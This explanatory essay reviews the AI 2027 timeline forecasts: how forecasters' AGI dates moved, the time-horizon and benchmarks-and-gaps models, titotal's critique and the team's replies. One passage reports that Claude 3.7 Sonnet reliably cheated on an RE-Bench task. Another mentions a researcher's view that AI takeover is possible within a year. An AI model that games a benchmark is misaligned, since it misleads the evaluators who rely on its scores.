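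The talk of delay also obscured how much earlier both forecasters' dates had become over the previous years. In 2018, Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance of machines matching human intelligence by 2040, which suggests a median of about 2070. His median had fallen to 2030 by the end of 2020 and to 2027 by the end of 2022. Lifland's fell from 2060 in 2021 to 2038 at the start of 2024 and 2032 by that December. These figures are only roughly comparable because they don't all refer to the same milestone. Kokotajlo's 2020 date was for the "point of no return", for example, while one of his 2023 dates was for AI able to do 99% of fully remote jobs. But the shifts are too large for different definitions to explain most of them.

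### What outside forecasters expected

Ryan Greenblatt's forecasts moved in a similar way. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that there had been reasonably strong arguments for very fast progress that year, with AI perhaps completing eight-hour software tasks half the time by August. Time horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 over the longer run. Progress had sped up, but without the big jump he had thought possible. Kokotajlo discussed this with Greenblatt in August, broadly agreed with him and gave the end of 2029 as a median for AGI.

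By April 2026, Greenblatt had moved his median for the full automation of AI research to about early 2031, roughly two years earlier than in August 2025, and he gave a 25% chance that it would happen by mid-2028. After more thought, he moved his estimate slightly later and said his views were not very stable. His milestone is closer to the superhuman AI researcher than to the automated coder because it includes choosing the experiments. He described his view on the automated coder as close to that of Lifland, whose median was then mid-2030.

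The gap is much larger between the group and the panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In April and May 2026, the institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. On the same assumption, the median superforecaster said 2047, but gave only an 80% chance of it happening this century, so a median without the assumption would be later.

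The panel's milestone is far broader than coding, so its 2050 date is more comparable to forecasts for TED-AI than to Lifland's 2030 for a superhuman coder. TED-AI is harder to reach than the panel's milestone because it has to match top experts. Even so, after the April 2026 revision, Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI was about mid-2029 and Lifland's was about mid-2033, both well over a decade before the panel's date.

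The disagreement about coding is smaller. The panel also predicted when AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the public 2037. Kokotajlo assumed at the time that an automated coder needs an 80% time horizon of one year, which is about 2,000 working hours, or eight doublings beyond eight hours. At four months per doubling, his estimate of the current pace, that would take 32 months. Starting from the superforecasters' date, an automated coder would arrive in late 2030 or 2031, not long after Lifland's median. The superforecasters may well expect slower doublings or a higher bar, but they seem to disagree with the AI 2027 team mostly about how quickly AI would go from coding to mastering every other kind of office work.

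The panel answered half a year before METR's report on Anthropic, which led several other people to revise their forecasts. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz surveys these reactions in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the revisions but worried that some people were going too far, too fast. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and said that without a slowdown he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. That implies a median in 2028, about a year later than the AI 2027 team's. He also thought many of these forecasters should have revised their forecasts months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already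 been describing how fast their internal work was going.

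## How did the first 2025 model get from task lengths to a date?

The simpler of the two models published with AI 2027 extends METR's trend in time horizons until AI can do tasks of the length a superhuman coder must handle. Lifland and Jurkovic called it the time-horizon-extension model. Its main inputs are AI's current horizon, the horizon a superhuman coder needs, and how long each doubling takes. Two smaller corrections account for cost and speed, and for models that companies have built but not released.

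### From 15 minutes to 10 years

Lifland and Jurkovic started at 15 minutes, METR's figure for the 80% time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025.

The forecasters disagreed most about the end point. Jurkovic chose a month and a half, or about 250 working hours, partly because the people METR hired to do its tasks would score a time horizon of only about 90 minutes. An AI might therefore outperform people at a lot of coding long before it could handle year-long projects.

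Lifland first thought a horizon of six months would be enough on real work, if task lengths were based on how long the best engineers take with strong incentives to be quick. He then raised the figure to ten years, or 20,000 working hours, because METR's tests are easier on AI than a real job is. Real projects often give poor feedback, for example. METR's human testers also weren't always experts, and they usually didn't know the code they were working on. On problems from METR's own software, they took 5 to 18 times longer than the software's maintainers. Slow testers make a task look longer, so an AI that completes it appears to have a longer horizon. Lifland's 80% range for the required horizon ran from one month to 1,200 years.

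Both forecasters used a median doubling time of 4.5 months. The task lengths METR measured had doubled about every 7 months since 2019 but about every 3.5 months since the start of 2024, and scores on another coding test, SWE-bench Verified, implied a doubling time of 2.5 months. The forecasters chose a value in between because the long trend had more data and the recent ones were faster.

To get from 15 minutes to Lifland's 20,000 hours, the horizon has to grow 80,000-fold, which takes about 16.3 doublings. Reaching Jurkovic's 250 hours takes about 10. The total time depends on whether the doublings keep a steady pace. If growth is exponential, every doubling takes 4.5 months. If it is superexponential, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before: 4.5 months, then 4.05, then about 3.6. If it is subexponential, each takes 10% longer than the one before. Lifland gave a 45% probability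 to exponential growth, 45% to superexponential and 10% to subexponential, while Jurkovic gave them 50%, 40% and 10%.

| Growth | Length of each doubling | Time to Lifland's threshold (10 years) | Time to Jurkovic's threshold (1.5 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Always 4.5 months | 73 months | 45 months |
| Superexponential | 10% shorter each time | 37 months | 29 months |
| Subexponential | 10% longer each time | 168 months | 71 months |

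Lifland and Jurkovic added a median of 4 months for cost and speed. This is a little over half of Lifland's 6.9-month estimate for an AI that starts at human level, because the AIs in METR's tests were already about 5 times faster than people and perhaps 5 to 10 times cheaper. They then subtracted 1.2 months because METR's trend covers released models, and a company's best model may still be internal.

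Together the corrections add about three months. Counting from April 2025, Lifland's median inputs give a superhuman coder in the summer of 2031 if growth is exponential and the summer of 2028 if it is superexponential. Jurkovic's inputs give early 2029 if growth is exponential and the end of 2027 if it is superexponential. Lifland's published median from this model was earlier, August 2027, mainly because the simulation also lets AI speed up AI research along the way.

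### A curve that reaches infinity in 45 months

The superexponential case has an odd property. The time needed for n doublings is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

However many doublings are needed, 0.9ⁿ stays above zero, so the total stays below 45 months. This limit is always the first doubling time divided by the rate of shrinkage, here 4.5 ÷ 0.1. The horizon becomes infinite at that point, around the start of 2029, so the predicted date is earlier than that however high the threshold is. The formula gives meaningless answers for later dates.

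Shrinking doubling times make the required horizon, on which Lifland and Jurkovic differed 80-fold, much less important. Raising it from 10 years to 100 adds 15 months on the exponential curve but less than two and a half months on the superexponential one. The rate of shrinkage matters far more. If each doubling took 5% less time than the last, Lifland's threshold would be 51 months away instead of 37. At 15%, it would be 28 months away.

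In April 2025, every superexponential run of the simulation used exactly 10%. Lifland later told Filan that this was a crude choice that seemed roughly reasonable.

A computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the curve in June 2025. One complaint was that the model allowed no uncertainty in the 10% figure, despite its importance. Lifland had already given the figure a range in his May revision, and that change moved the model's median later by only about a month. So the more serious question was whether there was a good reason to centre the range on 10%.

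titotal also described a test by a Reddit user, who ran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. Light travels about four and a half metres in that time. An AI that could do only such tasks would be useless, but the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still 2026, and the median was 2035. The formula shows why. The lower start adds nearly 36 doublings, which would take more than 13 years on the exponential curve. On the superexponential curve they delay Lifland's threshold by eight months.

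Lifland and Kokotajlo (2025) argued in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* that the test lowers the starting horizon without lengthening the first doubling time to match. On their view, doublings get easier because AI gets more capable, so a much less capable AI should face much slower doublings. Changing both inputs would shift the whole curve to the right. With the model's median inputs, the first doubling from 15 nanoseconds would take about 16 years, and reaching 15 minutes would take about 160 years.

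This answers the nanosecond test well, but it doesn't make the 45-month limit any more reliable, because the limit still depends entirely on the present doubling time and the assumed 10% shrinkage. METR's data supported a doubling time of 7 or 3.5 months, depending on the period. With 10% shrinkage, task lengths would reach infinity in 70 or 35 months, respectively.

### Should growth speed up at all?

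The most important argument in this model is about the curve's shape. In *The practical value of flawed models*, another reader who tried the code described setting the chance of superexponential growth to about zero because it looked suspicious. Lifland accepted that without superexponential growth, a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 would be much less likely, though he still put the chance above 10%.

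Lifland and Jurkovic had given several reasons to expect growth to speed up. One was that it seemed to have sped up already, with doublings about twice as fast in 2024, though they noted that few data points supported this. titotal replied that the change could be a temporary jump, or a move to a faster but steady pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed that the change was weak evidence.

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had an 80% horizon of 26 minutes. A footnote to the LessWrong copy of the response gives two estimates of the implied doubling time. The estimate measured from February, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released, is about 7 months, which matches the old trend. The estimate measured from the start of April, when the forecasting model was published, is about 4 months, but it counts only 3.2 months between April and August. The correct gap is 4.2 months, which gives a doubling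 time of a little over 5 months. This one result is therefore consistent with either a return to the old pace or something close to the 4.5-month doubling time in the model.

Lifland and Jurkovic also suggested that companies were releasing models sooner after finishing them, and that allowing for this would make growth look more superexponential. By their account, GPT-4 was reportedly released seven months after it was finished, and the more recent Grok 3 about one month after. titotal pointed out that shrinking delays have the opposite effect, because they make progress look faster than it is. If two models with those delays came out a year apart, their developers finished them 18 months apart. Lifland and Jurkovic now mark the argument as mistaken.

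That left two arguments that don't depend on recent data. In the first, Lifland says that going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes better planning, division of work and correction of mistakes. These skills help with every long task, and many times within each one, so improving them should lengthen the horizon a lot.

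titotal doubted this even for people. An amateur with tutorials can often do a week's programming, but a year-long project takes someone with years of experience. It seemed less likely still for language models, which learn from examples and have far fewer examples of long projects. titotal also worked out how fast the curve becomes. At a horizon of 1,000 work-years, it takes only about five weeks to reach 10,000. In five weeks of ordinary development, a company can't add much computing power or data, and nobody can count on a breakthrough.

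Those horizons are far beyond either forecaster's threshold, so the model's date doesn't depend on them. But the curve is already steep at Lifland's threshold of ten years, where the next doubling takes about three and a half weeks even before the simulation adds any help from AI.

Lifland later tried to check the 10% against his own programming experience. He estimated how hard some doublings are compared with others, without looking at what his estimates implied for the curve. Comparing the step from one to four hours with the step from one to four weeks implied that each doubling takes about 7% less effort than the last. Comparing the step from one to four weeks with the step from one to four years implied about 30%. His intuition was therefore that growth speeds up gently at first and then sharply. He concluded that the model's curve was too aggressive at short horizons relative to long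 ones, but he found no better curve that was as simple. He called this weak evidence, though other evidence was scarce.

### Does an infinite horizon make sense?

The other argument is that an AI able to do every task human experts can do, at least 80% of the time, has an infinite 80% time horizon by definition. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such an AI ever exists, its horizon must have grown faster than exponentially at some point. Lifland and Kokotajlo quoted this argument from METR's own paper.

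Lifland and Jurkovic had mentioned the idea of an infinite horizon in a footnote in April 2025 but doubted it, because people succeed less often at longer tasks and a very capable AI might too. If its success rate kept falling as tasks got longer, it would eventually drop below 80%, and the horizon would be finite. titotal didn't accept the idea either, because an infinite horizon seemed to imply a task that a person could finish only with infinite time.

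By December, Lifland thought a superintelligence would most likely have an infinite time horizon. He and Kokotajlo explained that some of the disagreement came from two meanings of "time horizon". One measures how hard tasks are, and some task will always be too hard for any AI. The other, which they use, measures how long tasks take people, so an AI can have an infinite horizon by keeping up with people on tasks of every length. They also require the AI to work at least as fast as a typical engineer and stay within a limit on computing power.

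To see whether success would fall on very long tasks, Lifland imagined human programmers working 100 times faster. Suppose a normal programmer has only a 2% chance of finishing a task in the time allowed. The sped-up programmer could make 100 attempts in that time. If the attempts are independent and the programmer can recognise a success, there is about an 87% chance that at least one will work. A superintelligence should do better. This estimate depends heavily on the attempts being independent, but a programmer who doesn't understand a problem may fail for the same reason every time.

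Even if the argument is right that growth must eventually speed up, this could happen after AI reaches the threshold for a superhuman coder. Lifland and Kokotajlo allowed that growth might stay close to exponential until shortly before the horizon became infinite, but thought such a sudden change unlikely. Lifland expected the speedup to become substantial at a horizon somewhere between weeks and months.

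The predicted date depends heavily on when growth starts to speed up. Suppose growth is exponential until the horizon reaches one 40-hour week, which takes 33 months, and each doubling then takes 10% less time than the last. Lifland's threshold is then 60 months away, compared with 37 if growth speeds up from the start. Jurkovic's is 44 months away, only about one month sooner than if growth never sped up. If Lifland is right about when growth speeds up and Jurkovic is right about the threshold, the speed-up hardly affects the date.

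Lifland's May 2025 revision moved in this direction. Only a quarter of the runs were superexponential from the start, and the chance of switching to superexponential growth increased with the horizon. This made the median date five months later. titotal thought the delayed switch was strange, because the model no longer used the apparent 2024 speedup to justify it. Lifland replied that the argument from skills is much stronger for long tasks than for short ones. That seems right, and it means the revised model follows the argument more closely than the original did.

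In the interview with Filan, Lifland gave superexponential growth a probability of about 90%, double his original figure, but he was very uncertain about how strong it would be. He still relied mostly on intuition for the curve's shape.

### Curves that fit the past and disagree about the future

METR had only 11 data points when titotal wrote the critique. titotal fitted two curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers. One had the same form as the model's superexponential curve, and the other sped up more gently. They fitted the data about equally well, but by 2030 the first gives an infinite horizon and the second gives a horizon of a few months.

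titotal went on to draw six curves, each with a plausible story about why growth might follow it. They put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never. The "never" curve levels off, as scores on most tests eventually do. Even a plain exponential leaves a lot of room. With METR's long-run doubling time of 7 months instead of 4.5, and the model's usual corrections, Jurkovic's threshold arrives in the spring of 2031 and Lifland's around the end of 2034.

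Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed with all this and said the passage "would have been very at home on our own blog", but they didn't think it was a reason to stop forecasting. In the interview, Filan similarly asked whether someone with different intuitions could fit the past equally well, have the horizon become infinite in 2045 rather than 2027, and be just as justified. Lifland answered that this problem was unavoidable until forecasters found a trend for which most of them agreed on how to extend it and what level of it would amount to an automated coder.

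titotal also ran the model backwards to see whether it matched the years before 2025. The superexponential version did badly. Lifland and Kokotajlo traced much of this to a bug in the part of the code that handles AI's help with research. Fixing it moved the model's median about nine months later. It also made the superexponential curve fit the past much better, and the exponential curve fit the earliest models worse.

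They acknowledged that the improved fit was partly luck, since they hadn't run the model backwards before publishing it. If they had, they would have found the bug. They also warned against relying much on such tests, because METR's trend combines three sets of tasks with different properties, and its figures for the earliest models may mean little. The warning is reasonable, but it also applies to the data they used for the forecast.

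titotal had used the median of each input rather than running the full simulation, as the worked dates above do. Lifland and Kokotajlo checked this shortcut and found that it made little difference to the date.

### The disputed graph

Most people who saw the forecast online saw a graph rather than the model. It showed METR's measurements and a curve rising from them to a superhuman coder in March 2027, with a note that each doubling was 15% easier than the last. The AI 2027 team posted it on their website and social media. When OpenAI released new models soon after publication, Scott Alexander wrote that their horizons "land on the faster curve we predicted". Kokotajlo posted that the new data seemed consistent with the prediction, though it was "way too early to call".

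titotal noticed that the model used 10%, not 15%, and that nothing in its published code produced the curve. The graph also put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15, and it left out METR's two earliest models. titotal objected most to the way the team had presented new results as support for a forecast when they had compared them with a different curve.

Lifland and Kokotajlo admitted that the curve hadn't come from the model. They had meant it as a simplified picture of the path in the AI 2027 story, and used 15% instead of 10% to roughly account for AI's help with research. Lifland had planned to replace the curve with an actual simulation run but ran out of time before publication.

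While preparing their reply, they described another mistake, which they had found well after titotal's critique. The graph's vertical scale is logarithmic, so every doubling of the horizon covers the same distance. The code should have applied the 15% reduction each time the horizon doubled, but instead applied it each time the curve's height on the graph doubled. The resulting curve rose too fast in 2025 but was about right by the start of 2027.

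They apologised, changed the text on the website and published a new graph showing real runs of the model beside the original curve. But they thought titotal had exaggerated the problem. The original curve was higher in 2025 than a typical run that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, so new AI models that matched the curve were ahead of the typical run. The correct graph would therefore have made their results look like stronger evidence for short timelines.

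They are right about the direction, but the episode gave readers the wrong idea of what the model had predicted, and a match over a few months is very weak evidence about the shape of a curve. Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted that the results had been only minor evidence, and that they mostly showed how fast horizons were doubling rather than whether the doublings were getting faster.

### Is a flawed model better than none?

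titotal's broader objection was that people were making life decisions on the basis of a model with little theory or data behind it. A physicist would want strong reasons for a model's form, or a good match with existing data, before relying on it. titotal declined to offer a rival forecast and recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty.

Lifland replied that people can't avoid the question. Someone deciding whether to go to law school pays a large cost now for a benefit spread over a career. A person who ignores AI because forecasts are speculative is assuming that it won't change that career soon, while a person who avoids all long commitments is assuming that it might. He agreed with titotal about robust plans, but said that "extreme uncertainty" gives little guidance until someone puts rough probabilities on it. Spreading the probability of AGI's arrival evenly over the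 next thousand years would justify very different plans from giving some weight to AI company staff who expect it soon.

Lifland first answered the critique in June 2025, calling the model the "least bad" one available and inviting others to do better. He and Kokotajlo later added that publishing it let readers see why the team thought 2027 was plausible and let critics find mistakes. The team had offered to pay people who found mistakes, and gave $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson.

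One commenter wasn't persuaded and argued that a forecast shouldn't be judged relative to other forecasts. The commenter said that with so many inputs to choose, the forecasters could get whatever date they already believed in, and the technical detail would make their intuition look like a measurement. Lifland said he had tried not to tune the inputs to his existing beliefs but had probably done so to some extent. He also said the work had changed the team's minds and was a large part of why Kokotajlo had moved his median to 2028.

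The commenter's point is a good reason to distrust the exact date, and the corrections support this. Fixing the problems that titotal and Johnson found, and a few smaller ones, moved the median with Lifland's inputs from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Lifland and Kokotajlo added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", but maintained that 30% was still high enough to plan for.

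They also called corrections of this size normal in a young field. They said, for example, that fixing the estimates of some key inputs in Tom Davidson's takeoff model would move its median for transformative AI from around 2040 to around 2030. That shift is more than four times as large as this correction and in the opposite direction.

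## How did the second 2025 model get from a benchmark to real engineering work?

The time-horizon model combines every difference between METR's tests and a real engineering job into one number, the time horizon that a superhuman coder needs. The second model, which Lifland and Jurkovic called benchmarks-and-gaps, estimates those differences one at a time, so Lifland gave it considerably more weight. It estimates when AI will match the best humans on a test of research engineering, then adds time for each skill that the test leaves out.

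### The benchmark

The benchmark is RE-Bench, which METR built from seven machine learning tasks, such as making code for a chip run faster or fine-tuning a small language model to answer questions. Each task comes with working code that could be much better. This code scores 0, and a human expert's reference solution scores 1. The median person scores 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. When the forecast came out, the best AI, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored about 0.6 if it could make several attempts and keep the best one.

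Lifland and Jurkovic used five of the tasks and left out two. An AI could do well on one of those two by luck, which makes it a poor test when only the best attempt counts, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on the other. Lifland and Jurkovic counted the benchmark as saturated once an AI averages a score of 1.5 without costing more than a person. About 95% of the human attempts score below 1.5, which they thought was roughly what the very best person would average.

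To estimate when the benchmark would saturate, the forecasters fitted a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. They had to assume a ceiling for the curve, and chose a score of about 2. The curve then reaches the saturation score of 1.5 sometime in 2026, and moving the ceiling by 0.25 moves that date by about half a year. A ceiling of 2 looks high, because the estimates of the highest achievable scores in METR's paper average 1.67. By the same rule of thumb, a ceiling of 1.67 would delay saturation by more than half a year.

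The forecasters then set their own ranges. Lifland and FutureSearch gave an 80% chance that saturation would come between September 2025 and the start of 2031, which implies a median of roughly the end of 2026. Jurkovic's range was August 2025 to November 2026, which implies a median of roughly the end of 2025.

### What the benchmark leaves out

An AI that saturates RE-Bench can do about eight hours of work on roughly 500 lines of code, with feedback from a scoring program. Lifland and Jurkovic expected such an AI to need substantial supervision on real eight-hour tasks. They ordered the remaining gaps so that each milestone includes all the earlier ones, and measured each gap in months of AI progress at the 2024 rate. The table gives each forecaster's medians.

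| Gap | What the AI must now be able to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Projects of up to about a month, with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | Change over 20,000 lines in files totalling over 500,000 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Missing feedback | Work from a vague description, without tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Handle several codebases that depend on one another | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
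| Specialisation | Do the exact projects of a leading AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Run 30 times as many agents as engineers, each 30 times faster | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Unknowns | Everything else a superhuman coder needs | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The first gap has the most data behind it. Lifland thought an AI that had just saturated RE-Bench would have an 80% time horizon of about 2.5 hours. His range for the horizon it needed centred on about 90 hours, which is about five doublings away. At about three months each, the doublings would take 15 months. The simulation, which lets doublings speed up or slow down, gives 18 months.

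The other estimates are much looser. For missing feedback, Lifland guessed ranges for how many months of progress an AI would lose if it could no longer keep the best of many scored attempts, what share of the missing-feedback problem that loss represents, and how much of the problem would already have been solved by closing the earlier gaps. He asked o3-mini, an OpenAI model, to combine the ranges, and the result of 0.8 to 45 months seemed about right to him.

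Jurkovic's estimate for the same gap shows how the model's arithmetic can lower a median. Jurkovic put the whole gap at 12 to 24 months and expected the earlier skills to cover half of it, which leaves 6 to 12 months. METR's data also showed AI performance on messier tasks lagging 7 to 15 months behind performance on tidier ones. But the model uses the geometric mean of the low and high ends of the range as the median. Jurkovic set the low end at half a month, in case training on easily checked tasks carries over to vaguer ones, and the high end at 18 months, which gives a median of 3 months.

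### Why FutureSearch's date came out three years later

The model's median date was January 2032 with FutureSearch's estimates and December 2028 with Lifland's. Both used the same range for saturation, so the difference comes mainly from the gaps. FutureSearch added 12.3 months more than Lifland for missing feedback, 9.2 for unknowns, 8 for large codebases and 6.6 for cost and speed, about 36 months in total. It also added about one month more for the two smallest gaps combined, but 5.3 months less for the time horizon. The net difference is about 32 months, close to the 37 months between the two dates.

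Dan Schwarz, one of the FutureSearch forecasters, explained their reasons in *Superhuman Coders in AI 2027 - Not So Fast*. The biggest disagreement was about feedback, the signals such as human ratings and automatic tests that companies use to train AI. Schwarz argued that if a task takes a person six months, researchers may need about as long to produce good examples of it or check an AI's attempts, so it is hard to see how they could train an AI to do it much faster than that. This argument is strong if AI must practise on long, vague tasks, but weaker if, as Lifland expected, an AI that has learned to plan and correct itself on long projects with tests can mostly manage without tests.

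FutureSearch also pointed out that AI agents used RE-Bench's scoring program 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts used it 3.4 times. Real projects rarely offer such a program. However, FutureSearch expected AI's dependence on it to fade by the time AI had crossed the first two gaps.

For large codebases, Lifland treated the amount of code like a time horizon. He judged the new milestone equivalent to about four times as much code as the last one, which is two doublings, or six months. He then halved that to three months because the tasks would change only in the amount of code. Schwarz replied that a 20,000-line change to a huge codebase is a different kind of work from a small change, so a trend in small changes is weak evidence about large ones. Companies might have to create artificial examples of good large changes, and FutureSearch expected that to be slow.

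The dispute about cost and speed is easier to judge. Lifland relied on data from the research group Epoch AI showing that the price of a given level of AI performance typically fell 50-fold a year, and on a faster fall in the cost of RE-Bench results. FutureSearch expected prices to fall about tenfold a year. In December 2025, Lifland added a note saying he had mistakenly reasoned about speed and cost instead of speed and the number of copies. The corrected calculation gives about 9 months from the RE-Bench data and 22 months from Epoch AI's. FutureSearch's estimate of 13.5 months is between these, and Lifland's estimate of 6.9 months is below both.

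Among the unknowns, Schwarz worried most about communication between agents. Even when people choose the research direction, a team told to speed up one piece of code must decide which approach to try first, which agent does each part and how to combine the parts.

FutureSearch's overall median was November 2033, nearly two years later than its model's median. Schwarz gave three reasons for the difference: governments might intervene or a crisis such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan might disrupt the industry; a leading company might suffer a setback; and companies might not make superhuman coders their top priority.

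### Why the medians don't simply add up

Adding the medians is a reasonable way to compare forecasters, but it doesn't give the model's dates because it leaves out two large effects that work in opposite directions. Lifland's medians add up to 42.5 months. Counted from the end of 2026, that gives the middle of 2030, a year and a half after his model's median.

One is that the ranges are lopsided, as in the earlier example of a project with two steps. Lifland's median for the missing feedback gap is 6 months, but his range runs from about 5 months below that to 39 months above it, so the average is about 21 months. With several gaps like this, there is a good chance that at least one will be very long. If the gaps were independent, there would be a 34% chance that at least one of Lifland's four largest would exceed the top of its range, and any that did would take 30 months or more by itself.

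Adding the medians of the gaps gives the exact median of the total only if the gaps are perfectly correlated, because then they are all at their medians together. The model uses a correlation of 0.7, on the reasoning that if one of these skills proves hard for AI, the others probably will too. By a rough calculation, this makes Lifland's median total about 50 months, instead of the 42.5 months his medians add up to.

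The simulation also includes help from AI, which shortens the wait. When RE-Bench is saturated, algorithmic progress is 5 to 60% faster than in 2024. By the time a superhuman coder arrives, it is 8.5 times faster in Lifland's median estimate and 5.5 times faster in Jurkovic's. When titotal removed this help from Lifland's version, the median arrival date moved four years later.

Part of that help came from the bug that affected both models. Suppose AI speeds up algorithmic progress 1.1 times at the start and 8.5 times at the end. Lifland and Jurkovic meant only the part of the speedup above 1 to grow, which would give 1.87 at the halfway point, but their code made the whole number grow, which gave 3.06.

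The model also halves the growth of computing power from 2029, when companies may find it hard to keep raising their spending, and slows growth in the number of human researchers at about the same time. This affects FutureSearch's forecast more than the others, because most of the wait it predicts falls after 2029.

Lifland's revision in May 2025 moved this model's median 15 months later, to March 2030. About eight of those months came from more careful modelling of diminishing returns to research. His changes to when superexponential growth begins had almost no effect, because the model requires only about five doublings. The curve that was so disputed in the first model therefore matters much less here. The forecasts for the gaps are harder to test, though, and Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledged that no benchmark at the time could settle when AI crosses those gaps.

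### A curve that the simulation never used

titotal considered this model worse than the first in many ways, because a more complicated model has to justify its extra parts. One objection was to the logistic curve. When titotal let the fitting program choose the ceiling, it found that AI was already close to its maximum score and would never reach 1.5. titotal didn't believe this either, but used it to show that the early part of such a curve can't reveal where it will level off. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that a ceiling of about 0.5 makes no sense when the reference solutions score 1, and that estimating the ceiling is better than not fitting a curve at all. They were right about that, but the estimate still largely determines the answer.

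titotal then found that the curve wasn't in the simulation. The published code contains nothing about RE-Bench scores, and draws the saturation date from the range that each forecaster entered by hand. The curve's own 80% range ran from early 2026 to early 2027. Lifland's ended four years later, while the most likely date in both forecasters' ranges was about half a year earlier than the curve's. Lifland said that the curve had informed these ranges and that he strongly favoured adjusting a fitted curve by judgment.

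titotal at first called this a clear-cut falsehood, believing that the write-up had left the ranges out. They were in a table in the section on RE-Bench. titotal corrected the critique and apologised for the word, but maintained that the write-up gave readers the impression that the curve supplied the dates. Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed that they should have explained the adjustment more clearly.

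titotal also asked why the model needed RE-Bench at all. METR had already measured AI's time horizon in early 2025, so the model could have started there. Instead, the forecasters had to guess what the horizon, the doubling time and the speedup from AI would be on some future date. The guesses don't fit together well. With a doubling every 4.5 months, the horizon would grow from 15 minutes to 2.5 hours by the summer of 2026. Lifland's median date for reaching that level was about half a year later, which implies a slowdown first, and Jurkovic's was about half a year earlier, which implies a jump.

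Lifland and Kokotajlo liked this part of the critique and agreed that RE-Bench perhaps should not have been in the model. RE-Bench was partly left over from a version they had built before METR published its work on time horizons. Without it, the gaps would have been the useful part of the model, and the disagreement with FutureSearch would have been much the same.

### What has happened since

RE-Bench scores rose quickly in 2025 but did not reach 1.5. The website AI Digest had asked several hundred people to forecast the best year-end score. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, their median forecast was 1.1, and the actual best score was 1.13, set by Google's Gemini 3 Pro. A smaller group on the forecasting site Metaculus had expected 0.933, according to *Best normalized RE-Bench score at end of 2025* (2024). Kokotajlo and Larsen overestimated the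 score, and AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists RE-Bench as the question on which they did worst compared with other forecasters.

Jurkovic's implied median for saturation, around the end of 2025, was therefore too early. Lifland's was a year later and could still be right. If scores kept rising at the 2025 pace, they would have passed 1.5 in the summer of 2026.

The comparison is loose, though, because the test had changed. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes 16 two-hour attempts at each task, 32 hours in total, while the forecast had assumed 16 hours. Google DeepMind also left out two tasks that need internet access and included the two that Lifland and Jurkovic had rejected, so the two sets of five have only three tasks in common. On the other hand, Epoch AI thought Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have beaten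 Gemini 3 Pro if anyone had tested them.

The release of Google's next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, left the question open. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* notes that in February 2026 the company reported gains in machine learning research over Gemini 3 Pro but published only a short summary.

Most of the people METR tested scored below 1.13, but Google DeepMind still judged Gemini 3 Pro to be far from able to replace one of its research teams. According to Epoch AI, an AI can score well on RE-Bench and still fall short in real research because the benchmark's tasks are tidy, give quick feedback and rarely run in parallel, while real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. Those differences are mostly the same as the gaps in the forecasting model.

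By 2026, AI seemed to have made the most progress on the first two gaps, time horizon and large codebases, whose milestones allow clear instructions and automatic tests. On MirrorCode, a software engineering benchmark, Anthropic's leading model of February 2026 scored 33%, and Epoch AI now lists a best score of 98%. Greenblatt also found that AI can often do massive programming tasks if the results are easy to check.

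His finding also suggests that the feedback gap is large. He estimated a 20-fold difference in time horizon between easily checked tasks and METR's tasks, which equals about 17 months of progress if time horizons double every four months. That is close to FutureSearch's estimate of 18.3 months for missing feedback and almost three times Lifland's. The comparison is crude and may understate the gap, because METR's tasks are much clearer than most real projects.

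FutureSearch has reviewed its other reasons for a late date twice. In October 2025, its *AI 2027, 6 Months Later* (2025) asked whether companies were using AI heavily to speed up their own research, as the scenario requires. Anthropic was doing so with its coding tool, Claude Code. OpenAI had moved towards consumer products, although it had also built a coding tool, and xAI's Grok 4 was probably not speeding up the company's research. FutureSearch took this as support for its view that commercial success might matter more to most companies than the race to AGI. But only one company needs to reach the milestone, and Anthropic was trying hard to do so. Its heavy use of its own tool also fits the forecasters' shared view that specialisation would be a small gap.

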